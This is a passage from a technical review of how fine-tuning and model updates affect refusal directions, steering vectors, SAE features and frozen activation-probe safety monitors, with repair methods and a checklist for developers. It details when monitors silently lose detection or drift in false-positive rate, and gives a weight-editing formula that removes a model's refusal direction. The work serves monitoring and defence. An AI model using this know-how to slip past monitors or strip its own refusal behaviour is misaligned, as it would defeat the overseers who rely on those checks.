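Du, Li and colleagues summarise this as limited transfer from base to post-trained models, but there is a large exception. Adding the base direction made the SFT model refuse 85% of harmless prompts, compared with 59% in the base model itself, even though the direction had a very low cosine with the SFT model's own. Removing it had no effect, so the SFT model evidently did not depend on it to refuse harmful prompts. A transfer test should therefore include both adding and removing the direction.

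In Gemma-2-9B, where the layer and token position were the same in the base and Instruct models, adding the Instruct model's own vector raised its refusals of harmless prompts from 2% to 75%, while adding the base model's vector raised them only to 9%. In Qwen-1.5-0.5B, the Instruct vector raised refusals from 3% to 68%, and the base vector raised them to 27%. The choice of position therefore can't explain all of the base vectors' poor transfer.

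A steering vector can have a different effect at each training stage even when it barely changes. Heidari and colleagues steered Olmo 3 towards the evaluation side and had another model score how clearly the outputs showed awareness of a test. In the 7B model, the peak effect grew from stage to stage. In the 32B model, it was largest in the base model, smaller after SFT and DPO, and larger again in Think. The directions from SFT, DPO and Think had cosines of at least 0.998. Such a small rotation is unlikely to explain the difference in effect, so later layers probably responded differently or the steering strength changed relative to the activations.

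#### Reasoning vectors within model families

Another test is to move trained steering vectors between related models. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train one vector per layer to improve mathematical reasoning, with all other weights frozen. They then moved each set of vectors to related models of the same size. In the table, 1 means the vectors helped as much as the receiving model's own, 0 means no improvement, and a negative value means they made the model worse.

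| Where the vectors moved | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| From base to instruct | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| From instruct to base | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| From base to maths | 0.36 | 0.32 | No maths model |
| From maths to base | 0.32 | 0.74 | No maths model |
| From instruct to maths | 0.21 | 0.05 | No maths model |
| From maths to instruct | 0.31 | −0.34 | No maths model |

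Sinii and colleagues take the results as a sign that fine-tuning largely preserves the directions behind improved reasoning. The median transfer kept only about a third of the gain, so "partly preserves" would be more accurate. Vectors also transferred better from base models to instruct models, where they kept 55% to 94% of the gain, than from instruct models to base models, where they kept 28% to 38%. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so rotation alone cannot explain the difference. The receiving models must respond differently, or the vectors must differ in strength.

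Some of the transfer may not involve reasoning directions. In a separate experiment on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector trained only at the last layer mainly made the model more likely to begin its answer with the word "To". Adding that word to the end of the prompt recovered about 75% of the vector's gain. Such a simple effect could transfer between related models even if their reasoning directions differed.

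#### Steering written into the weights

A developer can also build steering into a model permanently. To remove a unit direction $\hat r$, as Arditi and colleagues did for refusal, one replaces every matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream with

$$W' = (I - \hat r\hat r^\top)W .$$

None of these matrices can then write along $\hat r$ unless later training restores that component. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) tests whether fine-tuning does this. The abstract of *Does Downstream Fine-Tuning Undo Embedded Activation Steering?* describes matching experiments on five instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The experiments removed refusal or shortened answers, then applied ordinary fine-tuning or reinforcement learning from human feedback.

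The steered behaviour survived fine-tuning when the new training data did not contradict it, and weakened when the data did. But fine-tuning reversed less than 2% of the weight edit in every condition, even where the old behaviour largely returned. The proposed explanation is that fine-tuning restores the old behaviour through other weight changes instead of undoing the edit.

That explanation is plausible but unproven. Fine-tuning often changes weights by only a small fraction of their size, so the percentage could be low even if the restored component had an important effect. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* acknowledges that the experiments did not check whether the original direction still controls the recovered behaviour. Removing $\hat r$ from the fine-tuned model's activations would test this directly. If refusal disappeared again, the recovered behaviour would still depend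 on the old direction. In either case, a developer has to test the behaviour itself, because an edit can persist in the weights even if the behaviour it produced does not.

### Whether independent fine-tunes reach the same direction

If separate training runs moved a direction to the same place, a monitor built on one fine-tuned model might work on others. A high cosine between two fine-tunes does not prove this, because both inherit the base model's direction. Suppose each run turns it by an angle $\theta$, in unrelated ways. The two new directions then have a cosine of about

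$$\cos^2\theta .$$

If two fine-tuned directions each have a cosine of 0.8 with the base direction, we should expect a cosine of 0.64 between them even without convergence. Only a higher value suggests that training moved both the same way. Comparing the changes $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ directly is a cleaner test, provided the two changes are estimated from different prompts or the sampling errors are small.

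Each of Olmo's post-training stages starts from the previous one, so their close agreement is not evidence that separate training runs converge. The Llama models that Du, Li and colleagues compared are more informative. They treat the SFT model as an intermediate stage, but a team other than Meta's trained it from the same base model as Meta's Instruct model, using its own dataset, Tulu 3. Steering the Instruct model with the SFT model's refusal direction made it refuse 98% of harmless prompts, and removing that direction cut its refusals of harmful prompts from 98% to 36%. The two runs therefore produced directions that share much of their function but are not fully interchangeable.

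Emergent misalignment provides a similar test for harmful behaviour. It occurs when fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code, makes a model misbehave on unrelated prompts too. In 2025, Soligo and colleagues extracted a misalignment direction from one such model and used it to suppress misbehaviour in others, including some trained on different datasets. This is evidence that the direction has a similar function across fine-tunes of the same starting model, although the directions extracted from each fine-tune could still differ.

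One explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens something the base model already contains. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier studies that support this. Wang and colleagues found that "misaligned persona" features in base models became stronger after training on harmful content. Chen and colleagues found that existing directions for personality traits accounted for changes in behaviour after fine-tuning. If separate runs draw on the same existing features, they can converge without sharing any training data.

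But a base model may contain several such features, and different data may strengthen different ones. A monitor based on one direction could then miss other kinds of misalignment. To test for this, a researcher should first repeat the same fine-tuning with several seeds, then change the dataset. The spread across seeds shows how much the directions differ even when the data stays the same, so only differences beyond that spread should be attributed to the data. Testing each direction on the other fine-tuned models would show whether directions that point different ways still suppress the same behaviour.

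### Applying a base model's SAE to its fine-tune

An SAE trained on a base model provides a fixed set of directions for describing what fine-tuning changed. Galichin and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 65,536 features at three depths in each of six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, then applied the SAEs to the matching chat models.

Switching the text from general web data to conversations raised the SAEs' share of unexplained variance by about 5%. Switching from the base to the chat model added another 2% to 3%, so fine-tuning hurt reconstruction less than the change in data did. SAEs trained directly on the chat models and conversations did about 9% better. Reconstruction worsened very little for the Qwen SAEs, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to conversations in the base models' pretraining data.

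Good reconstruction would be unsurprising if the two models had nearly identical activations. Galichin and colleagues therefore looked at tokens where the activations had a cosine below 0.9, typically 13% to 17% of the total. On these tokens they computed

$$\mathrm{ER} = \frac{\|x_{\mathrm{chat}} - \hat x_{\mathrm{chat}}\|^2}{\|x_{\mathrm{chat}} - x_{\mathrm{base}}\|^2}, \qquad \mathrm{IR} = \frac{|F_{\mathrm{base}} \cap F_{\mathrm{chat}}|}{|F_{\mathrm{base}} \cup F_{\mathrm{chat}}|},$$

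where $\hat x_{\mathrm{chat}}$ is the SAE's reconstruction and $F$ is the set of active features. ER was between 0.3 and 0.7, so the SAE came closer to the chat activation than the base activation did. IR was between 0.1 and 0.5, so largely different features were active on the same token.

They call this feature drift, meaning that fine-tuning changes when existing features are active instead of creating new ones. But the low overlap needs a baseline. In a TopK SAE, even a small change in the activations can replace the features near the cutoff, and the researchers had selected tokens with large changes. Adding random noise of the same size as the fine-tuning change to the base activations would show how much overlap to expect from any change that large.

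#### The refusal direction in base-model features

Their test on refusal used Gemma-2-2B. For the base and chat models separately, they ranked the base SAE's features by how much more active each one was on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. For each ranking, they then used up to 64 of the top features to approximate the chat model's refusal direction.

| With 64 features | Chosen from chat activations | Chosen from base activations |
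|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the chat model's refusal direction | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Share of safe responses to harmful prompts after removal | About 10% | About 70% |
| Refusal of harmless prompts after addition | About 50% | Under 5% |

Only five of the 64 features appeared in both sets. The approximation built from the chat features had a cosine similarity of only 0.51 with the true direction, but removing it suppressed refusal about as well as removing the true direction. This supports the idea that the chat model uses directions the base SAE already contains, and that many of them did not respond to harmful prompts in the base model.

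This result leaves open whether fine-tuning created something new. With a cosine of 0.51, the 64 features account for only 26% of the direction's squared length. The 65,536 decoder vectors can also span the whole activation space, so a large enough combination could approximate any direction, new or old. The base and chat activations came from different template tokens, which may explain part of the difference between the two feature sets. Reading both models in the same format would make the comparison fairer.

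#### When raw activations and SAE features disagree

SAE features can appear to change far more than activations do. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B on four separate tasks and compared its activations before and after, both directly and through a 262,144-feature SAE trained on the original model.

| Fine-tuning task | Raw activation cosine, layer 7 / layer 22 | SAE feature cosine, layer 7 / layer 22 |
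|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.996 / 0.960 | 0.874 / 0.557 |
| Maths problems | 0.996 / 0.968 | 0.894 / 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 / 0.980 | 0.898 / 0.707 |
| Calling software tools, 50 examples | 0.999 / 0.976 | 0.949 / 0.873 |

The first three tasks used 2,000 examples each. Their SAE cosines at layer 22 fell steadily during training, while the raw cosines barely changed. Chopra interprets the difference as a large hidden change in narrow parts of the activation space.

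A simpler explanation for much of this could be that activations usually share a large average vector, which keeps raw cosines high even if everything else changes. Suppose this average makes up 90% of an activation's squared length, and that fine-tuning changes neither the average nor the activation's length. A raw cosine of 0.96 then falls to 0.60 when we subtract the average. This is close to the SAE value of 0.557, and the calculation doesn't assume any special features. The SAE's thresholds can amplify the remaining change by switching features on or off.

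The form of the change also varied with depth. Chopra subtracted the average change over all tokens and found the directions that explained the most remaining variation. At layer 7, one direction explained between 68% and 89% of this variation, depending on the task. At layer 22, the directions that disrupted the most SAE features each explained at most 33%. If the early-layer pattern holds for other models, a developer could check whether a concept's $\Delta$ lies mainly along that one dominant direction. If it does, the concept's apparent drift is probably a side effect of a broader change, and control directions from the same prompts should have moved the same way.

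## Checking and repairing a frozen probe after a model update

After a model update, a frozen probe keeps the weights, scaling and threshold chosen on the old model, while a refitted probe is trained from scratch on the updated model's activations. Comparing the two helps show why a frozen probe failed, because it can fail in three ways that need different repairs.

### Three kinds of failure

- **The signal is lost.** The updated model no longer separates the two classes linearly at that layer, so a refitted probe does badly too.
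- **The readout direction turns.** The classes are still separable, but along a direction that the old weights miss. The refitted probe has a high AUROC and the frozen one doesn't.
- **The scores shift past the threshold.** The frozen probe ranks prompts as well as before, but a different share of them now crosses the threshold.

A decline in a frozen probe's accuracy therefore doesn't show that the model has lost the information. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, tracked both kinds of probe during the post-training of open models and found that their accuracies changed differently.

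The third failure is the easiest to miss. Suppose the scores of benign prompts follow a normal distribution, and the developer sets the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above their mean, so that 1% of the scores exceed it. If an update raises every score by half a standard deviation, the threshold is only 1.83 standard deviations above the new mean, and 3.4% of the scores exceed it. The table also shows the effect on a looser threshold.

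| Change in benign scores | False positives, 1% threshold | False positives, 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 5.0% |
| Mean up by 0.5 standard deviations | 3.4% | 12.6% |
| Mean up by 1 standard deviation | 9.2% | 26.0% |
| Mean down by 0.5 standard deviations | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| Spread up by 25% | 3.1% | 9.4% |
| Mean up by 0.5 and spread up by 25% | 7.2% | 18.0% |

A shift of one standard deviation multiplies false positives by 9.2 at the strict threshold and by 5.2 at the loose one. The shift therefore most affects monitors that can tolerate only a few false alarms.

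If harmful and benign scores shift by the same amount, the AUROC doesn't change. With harmful scores three standard deviations above benign ones, it stays at 0.98, and the monitor catches 75% of harmful prompts before the shift. An upward shift of one standard deviation raises this to 95% but causes the extra false alarms. A downward shift of the same size lowers the share caught to 37%. The cosine between the old and new mean differences would not reveal either shift.

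### Ranking losses after small fine-tunes

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, June 2026) is the largest test of frozen probes. Duan trained logistic probes on Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, reading the last token of the chat-formatted prompt at six fixed layers. The four monitors covered harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information and refusal. The refusal monitor used XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts that share alarming words, for example prompts about killing a Python process and killing a person.

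The updates were either quantisation or fine-tuning with LoRA adapters. One adapter was for general instruction following, one for refusal and safety, and one for removing personal information. Duan also merged each adapter into the weights and trained a safety adapter on a 4-bit model (QLoRA). There were 2,520 comparisons, counting each combination of model, monitor, update, layer and probe seed separately. Duan counted an AUROC drop of at least 0.05 as large, and a probe with an AUROC below 0.70 as unusable.

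| Update | Comparisons | Median AUROC change | Large drop | Unusable afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8-bit or 4-bit quantisation | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Other weight-only quantisation | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| 8-bit weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

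The gap between quantisation and fine-tuning is too wide to be explained by the choice of cutoff, and it appeared in both models. But the evidence is weaker than 2,520 independent comparisons would provide. Merged adapters are the same fine-tunes served differently, so all 1,680 fine-tuned comparisons come from eight fine-tuned models, which makes Duan's confidence intervals too narrow. QLoRA's higher rate is also hard to interpret, because its only adapter was trained on safety data, while the LoRA figure averages over three kinds of training data.

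The monitors differed widely. The table's last column expresses the median AUROC change as a change in the distance $s$ between the class means, using the normal-score formula $\text{AUROC} = \Phi(s/\sqrt2)$.

| Monitor | Median AUROC before | Median change | Large drop | Approximate loss of separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% | 31% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% | 12% |
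| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Refusal | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% | 8% |

A fixed cutoff for the drop in AUROC favours monitors that start near 1, because they can lose more of their separation before reaching it. The refusal monitor would have to lose about 35% of its separation to fall by 0.05, but the personal-information monitor only 19%. This may be why the high-stakes monitor seems sturdier than the harmful-request monitor, although both lost about the same share of their separation. The personal-information monitor is fragile whether measured by AUROC or by the share of separation lost. Duan suggests that it depends on low-variance directions that fine-tuning easily displaces, and that some of the adapters retrained exactly the behaviour it monitors.

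For 42 of the comparisons, Duan also trained a new probe on the updated model's activations. These refitted probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so in most of these comparisons the signal was still present but the readout direction had changed.

A team with many probes may not be able to retest them all at once. Duan trained predictors to estimate the drops from information available before the update, such as the monitor, the layer and the probe's original accuracy. Retesting the 30% of probes with the highest predicted risk caught up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than simpler selection methods did. However, the predictions were barely better than a table of averages for a language model absent from the training data.

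### Why a turned direction can leave the ranking intact

In October 2026, Tsatsos found almost no loss of ranking after much heavier updates. Tsatsos trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. One was the developer's instruction-tuned model, and the other was a distilled model that DeepSeek had trained on about 800,000 examples produced with its reasoning model R1. The probes averaged the last eight tokens of each prompt, without a chat template. All test prompts came from types that the probes had not seen in training.

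| Base model and its AUROC on XSTest | Distilled: rotation | Distilled: AUROC change | Instruction-tuned: rotation | Instruction-tuned: AUROC change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 0.878 | 34.9° | −0.003 | 33.6° | −0.006 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 0.908 | 35.1° | −0.011 | 24.2° | +0.017 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, 0.899 | 31.2° | +0.003 | 17.4° | +0.027 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, 0.931 | 30.5° | +0.010 | 17.1° | +0.006 |

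The rotation is the angle between the mean differences of the base model and its successor. On OR-Bench, a separate set of toxic prompts and prompts that are alarming but not toxic, the change in AUROC ranged from −0.015 to +0.053. The XSTest results come from 450 prompts, and their intervals include losses of up to about 0.045, so they rule out a large loss but not a small one.

Rotation predicts little because a probe measures only movement along its own weights. For a frozen probe $w$, the separation on the updated model is

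$$s = \frac{w^\top r'}{\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma' w}},$$

where $r'$ is the new mean difference and $\Sigma'$ the new within-class covariance. The old mean difference $r$ doesn't appear, and neither does the angle between $r$ and $r'$. Suppose $w = (1, 0)$ and fine-tuning changes the mean difference from $(2, 0)$ to $(2, 1.4)$. The direction has turned by 35 degrees, but the classes are still two units apart along $w$, and the frozen probe ranks prompts exactly as well as before.

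If the classes were round and equally spread, and the mean difference kept its length as it turned, the probe would keep a fraction $\cos\theta$ of the successor's separation. For the distilled models, that fraction is 82% to 86%. Their probes kept 88% to 98%, which is consistent with part of the rotation being perpendicular to $w$, though the estimates are imprecise.

Even the full predicted loss of separation would have lowered AUROC only slightly. A probe trained directly on the distilled Llama model scored 0.930, and the loss expected from a 35-degree turn would reduce this to 0.886. That is 0.022 below the base model's 0.908, a small gap because the classes were further apart in the distilled model than in the base model. The transferred probe scored 0.897.

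Distillation also rotated directions unrelated to harmfulness. Among the 38 control directions, those built from arbitrary groupings of the prompts rotated about as much as the harmfulness direction, and the direction for prompt length rotated more. A rotation of 30 to 35 degrees appears to be normal for this kind of update, so it can't be used as a warning sign.

The base probes still produced many false positives at their default threshold. They flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless but alarming prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled models.

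### False positives at a frozen threshold

Shire and Kim (November 2026) measured threshold drift in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. They tested 16 pairs of older and newer public models, using two datasets for two of the pairs, for a total of 18 comparisons. For each pair, they trained harmfulness probes on the older model, chose the layer and penalty by validation, and set the threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts. They then applied the same probes and thresholds to the newer model.

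The first nine comparisons were mostly between a base model and its instruction-tuned version. The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of the nine. The other nine comparisons covered newer releases of instruction-tuned models and single post-training steps. In this second group, the rate doubled in two cases, fell by more than half in one and changed less than that in the other six. The kind of update may not explain the difference between the groups, because the probes in the first group read raw prompts and most in the second read chat-formatted prompts.

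| Update | False-positive rate, relative to before | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to Instruct | 17.4 times | 39.6% to 79.1% | 0.917 to 0.911 |
| OLMo 2 7B, base to SFT | 5.9 times | 71.0% to 89.8% | 0.973 to 0.976 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 times | 42.0% to 57.0% | 0.916 to 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to Instruct | 1.6 times | 37.1% to 42.7% | 0.909 to 0.913 |
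| OLMo 2 7B, DPO to Instruct | 1.1 times | 83.1% to 83.5% | 0.986 to 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 times | 73.8% to 36.5% | 0.978 to 0.973 |

In the first row, false positives rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. At these rates, a service with 100,000 benign prompts a day would get about 15,000 false alarms instead of 1,000. (The table's 17.4 differs slightly from the ratio of these two averages because it is an average of ratios over many random splits of the data.) The failure in the last row is more dangerous, because a sudden drop in alarms may look like an improvement even though the monitor is missing almost two-thirds of harmful prompts.

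AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 across the 18 comparisons, and none of the probes would have been stale by Duan's criteria. The problem also occurred when a small neural network replaced the linear probe. False positives then at least doubled in seven of the first nine comparisons. A looser threshold of 5% helped but did not solve the problem, since false positives doubled for five of the 18 linear probes and fell by more than half for another.

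Changing only the hardware made almost no difference in the one model where Shire and Kim tested it, but a very short fine-tune moved the false-positive rate away from 1%. They trained Mistral-7B on either ordinary instructions from Alpaca or safety data from PKU-SafeRLHF, and measured this error on a logarithmic scale. It was about five and a half times as large after safety training as after Alpaca training, and in both cases it was largest after 25 steps. Each result comes from a single training run.

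A large shift in activations can move them far along the probe's direction even when its cosine to the probe is small. In these runs, 25 steps of safety training moved the average benign activation by 51 units in standardised coordinates. The cosine of that shift to the probe was only 0.04, but this still meant a move of about two units along the probe's direction. After 25 steps on Alpaca, the average had moved by 29 units, but less than a tenth of a unit along the probe.

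#### The two-moment model

To explain the drift, Shire and Kim assumed that an update changes only the mean and standard deviation of the benign scores. If these go from $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ to $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$, an old score $f$ becomes

$$\tilde f = \mu_1 + (f - \mu_0)\,\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_0}.$$

The modelled false-positive rate is the share of transformed scores at or above the threshold $T$. This method keeps the shape of the original distribution, including any heavy tail, so it doesn't assume that the scores are normally distributed.

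Before scoring the second group of updates, they registered predictions for 63 combinations of update and layer. The modelled change in the false-positive rate was within a factor of 1.5 of the real one in 90.5% of these, but many of the rates had hardly changed, which is easy to model. In the 22 combinations with a larger change, the model was that accurate in 77%, compared with 41% for a version that adjusted only the mean. Both moments therefore matter, and together they account for most of the drift. The model uses the updated scores of the same prompts whose false-positive rate it reproduces, so it can only explain a change after it has happened.

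#### A check that needs no new labels

The same idea gives a check that a developer can run after any update. It needs only the benign prompts that originally set the threshold, scored again with the updated model. With their old and new means and standard deviations, the estimated change in the false-positive rate is

$$G = \frac{1 - \Phi\big((T-\mu_1)/\sigma_1\big)}{1 - \Phi\big((T-\mu_0)/\sigma_0\big)}.$$

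Shire and Kim raised an alarm when $G$ was at least 2 or at most 0.5. They compared this alarm with other checks on 156 combinations of update and layer from the first group. They used separate benign prompts to determine which false-positive rates had really doubled or halved.

| Check | Damaged thresholds flagged | Undamaged thresholds cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Duan's AUROC criteria | 1.9% | 100% |
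| Estimated ratio $G$ | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Counting stored benign prompts above $T$ | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Testing for any change in the benign score distribution | 96.6% | 54.3% |

Counting the prompts above the threshold works about as well as $G$ and assumes nothing about the distribution of scores. But the count relies on few prompts, since only ten of 1,000 start above a 1% threshold. $G$ uses means and standard deviations computed from all 1,000 scores, but it assumes a normal tail. If the two checks disagree, the developer should score more benign prompts before drawing a conclusion.

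### Why only one study finds large ranking losses

Shire and Kim do not explain why their results differ from Duan's. The three studies vary in too many ways to compare directly, but some explanations fit the evidence better than others.

| | Duan | Tsatsos | Shire and Kim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token position | Last token of the chat prompt | Average of the last eight tokens, no template | Average over the whole prompt or the user's message |
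| Penalty setting $C$ (smaller is stronger) | Not reported | 1 | 0.001 or 0.003 |
| Layers | Six fixed layers, all counted | Chosen on training data | Chosen by validation |
| Training prompts per probe | At most about 600 | About 400 | 3,200 |
| Monitors | Four | Harmful requests | Harmful requests |
| Main updates | Small LoRA fine-tunes | Distillation, instruction tuning | Public releases and post-training steps |

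**The choice of monitor** explains only part of the gap. Duan's most fragile monitor was for personal information, and the other studies had no similar monitor. But Duan also tested monitoring for harmful requests on a dataset that Shire and Kim used, and the counts in Duan's tables imply large drops in at least half of those fine-tuned comparisons.

**The kind of update** isn't a sufficient explanation either. Shire and Kim's own LoRA fine-tunes lowered the AUROC by a median of 0.009, compared with 0.037 for Duan's. Shire and Kim started from a base model, while Duan used instruction-tuned ones, so the starting point could still matter.

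**Weak regularisation**, which makes a probe rely more on low-variance dimensions, can increase the AUROC loss. In Shire and Kim's first group of updates, the worst loss at any layer was 0.106 with the selected penalty and 0.157 with a weaker one ($C = 1$). However, Tsatsos used $C = 1$ with far fewer prompts and found hardly any loss.

The loss also depends on the choice of layer. Shire and Kim saw larger losses at layers other than the selected one, but in eight of ten cases the loss at the worst layer was still less than 0.05.

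Token position is the most promising remaining explanation. The last token of a chat prompt belongs to the template, and the model prepares its reply there, so fine-tuning on replies could plausibly change the state at that position. An average over the user's text includes many positions further from the reply.

Laubrock provides indirect support. The study swapped internal states between the base and SFT versions of two models while they judged whether a human or an AI had written a text. From the middle layers on, the states at positions after the text, not those of the text itself, carried the change that training had made to the answers. In the earlier layers of one model, the text's own states also contributed. These results concern the models' answers, not the accuracy of frozen probes, but Duan's probes read the same kind of position where the change was concentrated.

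Shire and Kim also repeated their second group of tests with probes at the last position of the chat template. AUROC now changed by −0.048 from OLMo 2 base to SFT, instead of +0.003, and by −0.019 from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, instead of −0.004. The other changes were at most 0.012 in size. Threshold drift could also reverse. From Llama-3-Instruct to Llama-3.1-Instruct, false positives more than doubled when the probe averaged over the message, but fell by half when it read the last position.

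These results fit the explanation but don't prove it. Shire and Kim chose the layer and penalty again for the last position, and the prompt format also changed in the two updates with the largest losses. Duan found that probes on the model's responses lost more than probes on the prompt, 0.082 compared with 0.030, but in only 12 comparisons. A cleaner test would use Duan's fine-tuned models to compare probes trained at the last token with probes trained over the user's text, with the same prompts, layers and penalty. Until someone settles the question, developers should test the exact position their monitor uses.

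### Repairs and the data they need

#### Resetting the threshold

If only the scores have shifted, the developer can score benign prompts with the updated model and choose a new threshold that 1% of them exceed. In Shire and Kim's first nine comparisons, resetting the threshold this way brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target, whether the prompts were stored or fresh. The prompts must resemble the benign traffic that the monitor will see.

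A new threshold corrects only the false-positive rate. For the Mistral update in the first row of Duan's table, detection fell from 39.6% before the update to 35.1% after the threshold was reset. A small drop in AUROC can accompany a much larger drop in detection at a strict threshold. Across all of Duan's updates, the harmful-request monitor's median AUROC fell by 0.024, but its detection rate at 1% false positives fell by a median of 10 percentage points.

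The false-positive rate at any single threshold can also differ from the average. With 1,000 independent benign prompts, the tenth-highest score sets a nominal 1% threshold, and the true false-positive rate will usually be between 0.5% and 1.7%. With 5,000 prompts, the range narrows to between 0.7% and 1.3%.

Two other repairs use unlabelled traffic, and both depend on how much of it is harmful. Quantile transfer keeps the threshold at the same percentile of all scores. It worked well when 1% of the traffic was harmful both before and after the update. When the harmful share rose from 1% to 5%, the false-positive rate fell to between 12% and 31% of its target, because harmful prompts filled the top ranks and pushed the threshold up.

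Restandardisation recomputes the mean and standard deviation of each activation coordinate on the updated model. Shire and Kim trained their probes on equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts. When they restandardised with the same mix, the rate was 1.0 to 1.7 times the target, but with traffic that was 99% benign it was 5 to 24 times the target. Mostly benign traffic shifts the mean from the midpoint used in training towards the benign activations, so ordinary prompts look more harmful than they are.

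#### Realigning the activations

If the readout direction has turned, the developer can run the same unlabelled prompts through both models and learn a map from the new activations $x'$ back to the old ones $x$. The frozen probe then scores the mapped activation:

$$x \approx A x' + t, \qquad \text{score} = w^\top(Ax' + t) + b .$$

Mapping the new model's activations with $A$ and then applying the frozen probe $w$ is the same as using a new probe with weights $A^\top w$, so realignment changes the probe without labels. A ridge map minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the size of $A$. A Procrustes map is less flexible because it allows only rotations and reflections. To fit either map, the developer needs the old model or its stored activations.

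Duan tested realignment on another grid of 216 comparisons, 111 of which needed repair. All 111 met the success criterion of recovering half of the lost AUROC or exceeding 0.70. This criterion is easy to meet because many stale probes already exceed 0.70. The more convincing result is that realignment recovered at least 92% of the lost AUROC for both the personal-information and harmful-request monitors. Random rotations and maps fitted to wrongly paired prompts made the probes perform worse.

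However, good ranking did not make the original threshold reliable again. Shire and Kim applied both maps to their 18 comparisons and nine LoRA runs, keeping the original threshold. The false-positive rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with the ridge map and in 13 with the Procrustes map. One possible reason is that ridge predictions vary less than the activations they approximate, which narrows the spread of scores, but early tests of this explanation gave mixed results. Whatever the cause, a developer who realigns the activations should also reset the threshold.

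#### Relative representations

A probe can also be designed in advance to depend less on the model's coordinates. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, replace each activation with its angles to a fixed set of example prompts, called anchors. If $g(x)$ joins the activations from several layers into one long vector, the input to the probe for anchor $a_j$ is

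$$R_j(x) = \arccos\left(\frac{g(x)^\top g(a_j)}{\|g(x)\|\,\|g(a_j)\|}\right).$$

Uniformly rescaling the activations does not change these angles. In a test following Duan's setup, probes were trained on XSTest for two Qwen2.5 models, which were then fine-tuned on refusals. After fine-tuning, AUROC fell by 4.8 to 9.8 points on a 100-point scale for ordinary probes and by 0.1 to 4.2 points for the anchored probes.

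The anchors may not account for all of the improvement. The anchored probes combined six layers, whereas the result for ordinary probes is an average over six single-layer probes. Single-layer anchored probes did somewhat better than ordinary ones on the 3-billion-parameter model, but worse after every update of the 7-billion-parameter model. Testing an ordinary probe that combines all six layers would show how much the anchors add. Recomputing the anchors with the updated model did not reliably help. The experiment measured only AUROC, so the threshold would still need checking.

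#### Refitting the probe

Refitting a probe requires labelled prompts, but some existing labels can be reused. Whether a request is harmful doesn't depend on the model, so the original training prompts can keep their labels when they are run through the updated model. Labels that describe the model's own behaviour, such as whether it refused, have to be collected again.

A refitted probe may match the old probe's AUROC but miss different attacks, so it needs the comparison of scores among harmful prompts described earlier. It also needs its own threshold.

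| Repair | Data needed | What it can restore | What still needs checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset the threshold | Benign prompts that resemble the traffic | False-positive rate | Detection rate |
| Quantile transfer | Unlabelled traffic from before and after, with the same harmful share | False-positive rate | Whether the harmful share has changed |
| Restandardise | Prompts with the probe's original mix of classes | False-positive rate, roughly | False-positive and detection rates |
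| Realign | The same unlabelled prompts in both models | Ranking | The threshold, which usually needs a reset |
| Relative representations | Anchors and a suitable probe, prepared before the update | Much of the ranking | The threshold, and whether anchors or extra layers help |
| Refit | Labelled prompts run through the updated model | Ranking, if the signal survives | The new threshold and which attacks the probe misses |

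### A checklist for each update

1. **Prepare before the update.** Save the probe's weights, scaling, threshold, layer, token position and prompt format. Keep at least 5,000 benign prompts for a 1% threshold, a labelled set of harmful prompts from every category that matters, and the old model's activations on both.
2. **Compare the inputs.** Check whether the chat template, system prompt or tokeniser has changed. If so, test the old format as well where possible, to separate the effect of the format from that of the weights.
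3. **Measure the false-positive rate first.** Score the stored benign prompts with the updated model and count how many exceed the old threshold. Compute $G$ as a second opinion. Treat a large fall as seriously as a large rise.
4. **Measure detection at the old threshold.** Use the labelled harmful prompts and report each category separately, because an overall average can hide the loss of one.
5. **Compare the frozen probe with a refitted one.** Use the same layer, position, penalty and test prompts for both, and compute the AUROC of each.
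6. **If the frozen probe still ranks prompts well, reset the threshold.** Use benign prompts from current traffic if their labels are reliable.
7. **If only the refitted probe ranks them well, realign or refit, then set a new threshold.** Realignment is the cheaper choice when labels are scarce. Refitting is simpler when the old labels still apply.
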